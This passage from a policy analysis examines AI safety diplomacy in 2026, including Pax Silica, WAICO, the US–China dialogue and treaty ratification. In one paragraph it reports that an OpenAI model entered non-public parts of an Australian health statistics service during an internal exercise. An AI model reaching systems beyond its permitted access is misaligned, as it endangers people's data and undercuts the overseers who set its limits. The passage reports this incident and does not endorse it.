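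Signing, however, does not commit a state to ratify. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, so it was not in force. The concession on companies has so far secured a signature from the United States but no binding commitment, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

The treaty can take effect without the United States. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU's ratification covers 27 countries but counts only once, so four more are needed. It does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Fifteen members outside the EU have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and any three of them could meet the member-state requirement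 by ratifying.

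## Do separate dealings with the United States and China divide other states on AI safety?

The EU held 27 governments to one position in Strasbourg because its law let the Commission negotiate for all of them. Few states outside the EU have a similar arrangement. In 2026, most governments decided on their own how to deal with the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. The United States was recruiting partners for Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, and China was founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In September, the two countries also began a dialogue with each other.

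A government that accepts chips or investment from the United States or China may become less willing to demand safety inspections that its supplier dislikes. If enough governments react this way, the result would be like the earlier example, where separate offers defeated a demand that would have benefited all three states.

### What each channel offers

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven members: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. It had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Members cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors and AI infrastructure, and hope to attract investment. On 15 November, ten governments, including those of India, Qatar and Singapore, signed a further declaration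 in San Francisco. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the declaration covers the transport networks, energy systems and digital platforms that advanced AI needs. Bean defends Pax Silica but notes that critics call it unfocused, non-binding and centred on the United States.

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed at the end of July. The total later reached 38, according to the Russian business site Клерк.ру's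 *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, which adds that WAICO will help members share technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research and education projects.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Members | 7 at the start, 25 by August 2026 | 29 at the start, later 38 | 2 |
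| Main benefit to members | Investment and a place in the supply chains for chips and minerals | Shared technology, education projects and a say in standards | Warnings of serious incidents |
| Safety content | Recognises that trustworthy AI systems are essential to security | Aims to keep AI developing in a safe direction | Discussion of risks, and incident alerts |

### What the two powers have agreed with each other

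US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue in September. It took place during the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up the incident channel. At the same summit, they also reached a consensus on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Combining AI and trade in the same talks makes it easier to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, but it also means that a tariff dispute could disrupt the AI talks.

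According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has explained who will staff the incident channel, which incidents qualify or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's concern, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

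After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December.

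Two days before the Shenzhen summit opened, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The dialogue has therefore not replaced competition between the two powers, which still affects third countries.

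Those countries would benefit if the incident channel prevented a crisis between the powers, but they may learn nothing through it about incidents that affect them directly. OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Neither power has suggested that the US–China channel would oblige it to tell Australia about such an event. The September Call, which Australia endorsed, asks governments to share reports of serious incidents more widely.

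### Do the conditions for divide and conquer hold?

Separate offers divide a group most effectively when each member's gain from holding out depends on whether the others hold out too, and when members find it hard to reassure one another. Other governments' dealings with the United States and China only partly fit this description.

Both powers make separate offers to other states. Kazakhstan signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves the American chip company Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*. The same article cites research that found Chinese grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. However, no published account describes either power asking a government to stop demanding tests or inspections in return for such help.

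The closest evidence is a US State Department warning that no country could be trusted in Pax Silica if it also took a substantial part in promoting "a competing vision for super intelligence" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The warning is obviously aimed at WAICO, but its wording is broad enough to cover a safety regime that Washington disliked.

Having a second power to deal with also changes the bargaining. In the inspection example, three states faced one power, and a state that refused its offer had no other power to turn to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that China has to court third countries because the United States already has a strong network of allies, which gives leverage to what Chan calls "swing countries". A swing country can ask each power to improve on the other's offer. But it does this best alone, and it competes for investment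 with the countries it would need as partners in a joint demand. Competition between the powers could therefore get these countries more technology while making them less united on safety.

What a state gains by holding out depends on other states only if they have made a joint demand. One country without a frontier model would probably achieve little by insisting on inspections of American or Chinese developers. A group that supplied much of the two powers' minerals, chipmaking machines or data-centre sites could put pressure on them by threatening to withhold these, and each member would then depend on the others to stay firm. Nobody has organised such a group. The Call asks companies to accept mandatory testing, but its supporters have not threatened to withhold anything from companies that refuse. If one government declines to endorse the Call, endorsement is therefore still almost as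 worthwhile for the others.

These governments communicate fairly well. Delegations from 163 states met at the UN Dialogue in July, and 20 governments coordinated to launch the Call. They can also see who has joined each group. The State Department published the full list of countries that signed Pax Silica's new declaration on AI policy in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The terms of individual deals are harder to see. This secrecy would suit a power trying to divide a group, but it is weak evidence of such a strategy because companies and governments keep commercial terms confidential for many other reasons.

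### Kazakhstan and Singapore

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign the WAICO agreement. The country has minerals and cheap electricity that both powers want. It hopes to get technology partnerships and manufacturing jobs from Pax Silica and a voice in setting standards from WAICO.

"Everyone is hedging," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told The Korea Times. Mari Pangestu, who helps to lead Indonesia's National Economic Council, also wants to "be part of both", although Indonesia has so far joined only WAICO. On this view, overlapping membership is a sensible way to avoid depending on one supplier, not a sign of a split. The published accounts of Kazakhstan fit this view better than a story of divide and conquer, because they mention no safety demand that it dropped. Chinese investment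 there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, before WAICO existed, so it was not a payment for joining, or at least not a simple one.

Hedging works only while both powers tolerate it. Suppose American technology is worth 10 to a country, Chinese technology is worth 6, and the two together are worth 13 because they partly overlap. If the country joins both groups and Washington expels it with probability *p*, its expected benefit is 13 − 7*p*, which is more than the 10 it would get from the United States alone if *p* is below about 43%. The State Department's warning will therefore change decisions only if governments think Washington is fairly likely to act on it, and they will find that harder to believe each time a country stays in both groups unpunished.

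Kazakhstan was not among the first ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. Its absence could be an early sign of exclusion, but most members of Pax Silica had not signed either, and Washington expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within about a week.

Singapore is a better test because it has taken a position on safety. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, and nine months later it endorsed the Call for mandatory testing, which the United States did not endorse. It then signed the San Francisco Declaration in November and has said it is considering joining WAICO. Membership of the American group evidently did not stop Singapore from asking for stricter rules than the United States wanted, and the United States kept working with it afterwards.

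Singapore risked little by endorsing the Call, though. The Call binds nobody, and no published account suggests that the United States asked Singapore to stay out of it. Singapore may have more reason to be careful now. News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre operator, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. The new American rules stop Chinese companies from using high-end chips remotely in third countries, a business that matters to any country with large data centres. Singapore's position at the UN Dialogue in May 2027 will be more informative than this endorsement, especially if it is negotiating with Washington over chips at the time.

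### Does access to technology buy silence on safety?

A country can join both a supply-chain agreement and a safety agreement. It can promise to diversify its sources of gallium and still want independent tests of new models. The European Commission was responsible for the AI Act, one of the world's strictest AI laws, when it signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU in June, and its president endorsed the Call in September.

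The AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries signed around the Pax Silica summit in June, is harder to separate from safety. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A signatory might find it awkward to support mandatory testing a few months later, but the wording doesn't rule out testing, and a government could argue that reliable models are good for growth.

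There is some evidence that membership in Pax Silica does not keep states silent on AI safety. Of the six countries that founded it with the United States, at least four supported a safety text that Washington did not join. Australia and Singapore endorsed the September Call, and Britain and Japan signed the Paris Declaration in November. Britain and Japan chose the softer of the two texts. Their ties to the United States may have influenced that choice, and so may the fact that leading companies had signed the Paris text but not the Call.

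On the Chinese side, the strongest hint of a link between access and safety comes from Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO. Its foreign minister told the Security Council in September that keeping human control over AI was the top priority, but also warned, in words China could have used, that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reads this as a criticism of American chip controls, and possibly of safety rules that would favour a few top models over open ones.

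Pakistan may well have held this view already. In the consultations before the July Dialogue, when WAICO had no members yet, governments put capacity-building ahead of safety. Many developing countries wanted access before they joined an organisation that promised it. An observer who read only their statements after July might wrongly conclude that China had persuaded them to care less about safety.

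WAICO's members do not act as a bloc on the subject either. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at the organization's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for action against military uses of AI. Iran also demanded affordable access to models and computing power for all countries. Brazil and Russia, both founding members, took opposite sides in the November talks on autonomous weapons.

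Some cooperation also crosses the divide. China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting international rules on the military use of AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report citing the *South China Morning Post*. The Netherlands also endorsed the Call and signed the Paris Declaration.

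All this evidence concerns what governments said, so it cannot be used to distinguish a government that wanted inspections but kept quiet to protect its chip supply from one that never wanted them. Researchers could learn more by comparing what governments wrote in the consultations before July 2026 with what they ask for before May 2027. If countries that joined either group dropped demands that similar countries kept, that would suggest that membership had an effect, though it would not show whether the United States or China had asked them to drop those demands.

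### Should the two powers reach agreement first?

One argument for putting US–China talks first is that other countries have little to limit. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Korea Times that perhaps only the United States and China can build very large, powerful models. If so, as with limits on weapons, an agreement between the two would cover most of the danger. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who thinks the two leaders could create political space for others without a formal agreement, by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

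Two powers can also agree to do very little. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and said that AI should always remain under human control, so China's position was at least more complicated than Trump had said. Still, the results so far are an incident channel without published thresholds and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. A few days after the summit, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China says this partly because it wants the support of countries that have more influence in the UN than in a two-power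 dialogue, but it still does not publicly regard the talks as enough.

The opposing argument is that other countries must act together or accept whatever the United States and China decide. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warn that even Britain and Germany depend on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing" for access to advanced systems. A coalition could change this if it controlled something both powers needed. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes advanced chipmaking equipment. The Dutch foreign minister has publicly opposed an American bill to tighten limits on exports of such equipment to China, and insists that export controls are for the Netherlands to decide. Few countries have such an asset, so most would need partners.

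Pax Silica may make such a coalition harder to form, even though it does not mention safety. It brings many of the countries with the most useful assets, including Japan, South Korea and the EU's members, into an American-led arrangement to keep minerals and chips flowing. These countries could hardly threaten to interrupt the same supplies to get inspections of American developers. But the declaration is not binding, and its members had not planned to use their exports this way before they joined, so the lost leverage is mostly theoretical.

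*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with other states as members. Members would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Because they would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify how they were used. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

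The two powers would lead the coalition because no limit on training would work without them, and the other states would join as members. This is very different from the Call, whose supporters went ahead without either power, and from the present dialogue, which excludes everyone else. The coalition would also go much further than anything the two governments have discussed in public.

The other members of such a coalition would have some leverage. Chips move through many countries, and the November restrictions on renting them abroad show how easily a developer can use computing power outside its own borders. The two leaders would therefore need inspectors in places such as Singapore, the Gulf states and perhaps Kazakhstan's planned data centres. Governments there could ask for a say in the rules in return for admitting them. They would probably get more if they agreed on their terms together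 before Washington and Beijing approached them one at a time.
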